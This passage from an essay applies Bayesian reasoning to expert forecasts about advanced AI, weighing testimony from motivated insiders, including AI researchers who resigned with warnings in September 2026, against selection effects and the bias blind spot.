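odds afterwards = odds beforehand × weight of testimony

Suppose a reader thinks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and asks an expert to say yes or no. An expert with no stake in the answer would say yes 80 per cent of the time if HLMI will arrive by then, and 20 per cent of the time if it won't. Her yes has a weight of 4 (80 divided by 20), which raises the reader's odds from 3:7 to 12:7, or 63 per cent. The table adds an expert who wants to say yes and one who would rather not.

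| Expert (invented) | Says yes if true | Says yes if false | Reader's estimate after a yes | Reader's estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Gains by saying yes | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Loses by saying yes | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

The motivated expert's yes is still some evidence, because she is more likely to say yes if that is the right answer, but it raises the estimate only to 40 per cent. If she says no, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent, lower than after a no from the expert without a stake, because only strong evidence would make her give an answer she doesn't want.

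Taken literally, "They believe it *only* because they want it" means that the expert would have said yes just as readily if the forecast were false. The weight is then 1, so even this most damaging version of the charge leaves the reader at the starting estimate of 30 per cent. The charge also goes well beyond what experiments on wishful thinking have shown, since the biases they found were modest.

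Experts more often give a probability than a yes or no. If a reader knew that an expert's wish had doubled the odds, the reader could halve them again, which would turn a forecast of 46 per cent into 30. But nobody knows how much a real forecaster's wish changes the odds. If it might have done anything from leaving them unchanged to quadrupling them, the unbiased estimate could be anywhere from 18 to 46 per cent.

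### The warnings of September 2026

Courts in many countries give extra credit to statements that harm the speaker's own position, which lawyers call statements against interest. The bottom row of the table shows why. Reporters made a similar argument about Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months and that his shares would have vested, or become his, after six. Coxon told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, which relies on Mills's report, contrasts him with earlier leavers and says that most of them had cashed out first. Mills had written only that they "presumably" left after their stock vested.

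The shares Coxon gave up are good evidence that he is sincere, since he could have waited two months, received them and given the same warning. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and these could gain value if talk of terrifyingly powerful machines attracts investors to the whole industry. But according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he has also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably lower the value of those shares. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone who only wanted to cause a sensation would have left out.

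Coxon's sincerity doesn't make him right about the danger. His best-known claim is that other researchers fear extinction by the end of the decade. He worked beside them, so he is a good witness to what they believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), publicly confirmed the belief while still employed there. According to International Business Times, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Common Dreams quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, saying much the same about researchers in general. Together, these statements make it hard to believe that the researchers are faking their fear. Coxon says that current models pose no risk of extinction, so whether the fear is justified depends on how well these researchers can judge future systems.

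Hubinger made two further statements in his reply, and they deserve different weights. One was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes this admission in its summary of the story. As Anthropic's head of alignment science, Hubinger is in a position to know, and the admission embarrasses both his employer and his own team. It does suggest that the team's work is badly needed, but he would have little reason to deny that Anthropic had a plan if it did.

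Hubinger also estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Neither he nor anyone else has special access to the answer. Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure is similar, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Giving the number is also less risky for Hubinger than it would be for someone at a company that denies the danger, since Anthropic is known for caution. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, which an employer would like to hear.

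### What a warning can bring

Sceptics answer that a warning can benefit the person who gives it in other ways, such as by bringing them attention. Within two days 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED all interviewed him. But few resignation posts reach nearly that many people, so he could hardly have counted on it. He also says that at first he decided only to leave.

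A warning can also bring influence over the law. Large AI companies may welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and frightened legislators are more likely to pass such rules. This would be a good reason to distrust a company that called for expensive licences, but it fits the proposals of September 2026 less well. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the insiders' warnings while promoting a bill with Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that the bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body had set rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. A halt could help a leading company a little if it could keep selling its existing models while nobody caught up, but a permanent ban would take away much of what its investors are paying for.

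Coxon describes a subtler motive among his former colleagues. They believe that nobody else will build AI responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Their fear therefore gives them a reason to continue well-paid and exciting work. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pressing ahead. This motive could lead Anthropic's staff to exaggerate how reckless their rivals are. It explains less well why they would exaggerate the danger of their own systems, because believing that AI is safe would give them an even more comfortable reason to keep building it.

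A reader may not know whether an insider gains or loses by giving a warning. If both seem equally likely, the reader can average the bottom two rows of the table. The expert would then say yes 67.5 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 32.5 per cent of the time if it is false, so a yes would raise the reader's estimate from 30 to 47 per cent. A clear statement against interest would raise it to 77 per cent.

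The calculation assumes that the reader picked the expert before hearing the answer. But the public heard of Coxon because he gave the warning, and heard nothing from most of the colleagues who stayed. News coverage selects people, as lawyers do when they choose experts who will help their side. Ballantyne notes that a sensible juror allows for the lawyer's selection, even if every expert is honest.

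Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1 per cent chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is serious and a 0.2 per cent chance if it isn't. A warning from one employee chosen in advance is five times as likely if the danger is serious, so it has a weight of 5. But at least one warning from the whole staff is almost certain if the danger is serious and still 86 per cent likely if it isn't. News that *somebody* resigned with a warning therefore has a weight of only about 1.16, and raises the estimated probability of serious danger from 30 per cent to 33.

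The number of warnings is more informative. On the same figures, about ten employees would warn if the danger were serious and about two if it weren't. However, colleagues influence one another, so ten warnings from them are weaker evidence than ten from strangers. The warnings also need to be about the same danger. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down other AI companies, which presumably cost him a lot of money, but his stated concern in Common Dreams was the power these companies concentrate, not extinction.

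### When the biased witness knows most

Ignoring every forecaster with a motive would exclude most of the people who have seen the newest systems. Ballantyne uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen to show what is wrong with doing that. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man beside you thinks the opposite. When you learn that he is Aksel's father, you reasonably discount his opinion. Ballantyne adds that the father might also be a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students. In that case, you could no longer conclude that he is biased just because he is Aksel's father.

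The judge's expertise in Ballantyne's example includes practice at setting his favouritism aside. Few AI researchers have had that sort of training, and knowledge alone didn't make the football fans less partial. But researchers' knowledge can still make up for some of their bias. Suppose an insider badly wants HLMI but has tested unreleased systems, and would say yes 98 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 30 per cent if it is false. Her yes raises the estimate from 30 to 58 per cent. An outsider with no stake and little information, who would say yes 60 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 40 per cent if it is false, raises it only to 39 per cent.

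An insider's advantage also depends on what she is forecasting. If she works on an unreleased model, she may know what it can do months before outsiders, but she has no such head start in predicting how quickly hospitals will buy it or whether a government will ban it. Her motive should therefore count more heavily against her forecasts about jobs or extinction than against her forecasts of next year's AI test scores.

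### A charge that every side can make

People are poor judges of who is biased. Emily Pronin and other psychologists, whose work Ballantyne reviews, have found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. People judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal a bias. Showing people a detailed account of what someone else was thinking doesn't remove the blind spot, even when they believe the account.

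Disagreement makes people more likely to see bias in others. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq thought the US president was more biased by self-interest than students who supported it did. People tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so when well-informed people disagree with them, bias seems the obvious explanation. They can also expect more bias in others than there is.

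Discounting a forecast because of the forecaster's motive easily becomes circular in arguments about AI. A sceptic decides that a researcher's early date is absurd, infers that the researcher must be hoping for immortality, and then dismisses the date because of that hope. The evidence of bias has to come from somewhere other than the disputed forecast. It does in the case of Aksel's father, who is related to Aksel regardless of who played better. Owning shares in an AI company is also independent evidence of bias, as is an interview in which a forecaster says he wants machines to succeed humanity.

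People who question a forecaster's motives may also have motives of their own. A sceptic who suspects forecasters of longing for immortality may have built a reputation on denying that AI will ever replace humans, and a safety campaigner who suspects executives of greed may depend on donors who expect a catastrophe. Ballantyne compares people in this position to a pilot who knows that thin air can impair her judgement without her noticing. She can't rely on rechecking her fuel calculations, because the thin air may impair her checking too, so she needs an oxygen detector. Arguing against one's own view is a common remedy for bias, but people who try hard to do it sometimes become more convinced that they were right. Ballantyne concludes that we should often be less confident in our disputed opinions, since we can't dismiss opponents as easily as we would like.

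That conclusion doesn't mean that everyone is equally biased. *Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist pressure from people who disagree. This seems right, but the blind spot makes it hard for believers to know whether they are biased.

A reader can at least apply the same discount to both sides. Suppose an enthusiast says HLMI will arrive by 2040, a sceptic says it won't, and their motives are equally strong. With the table's figures for motivated experts, the two statements cancel out and the reader stays at 30 per cent. A reader who discounts only the enthusiast, treating the sceptic as having no stake, ends up at 15 per cent, and one who discounts only the sceptic ends up at 52 per cent.
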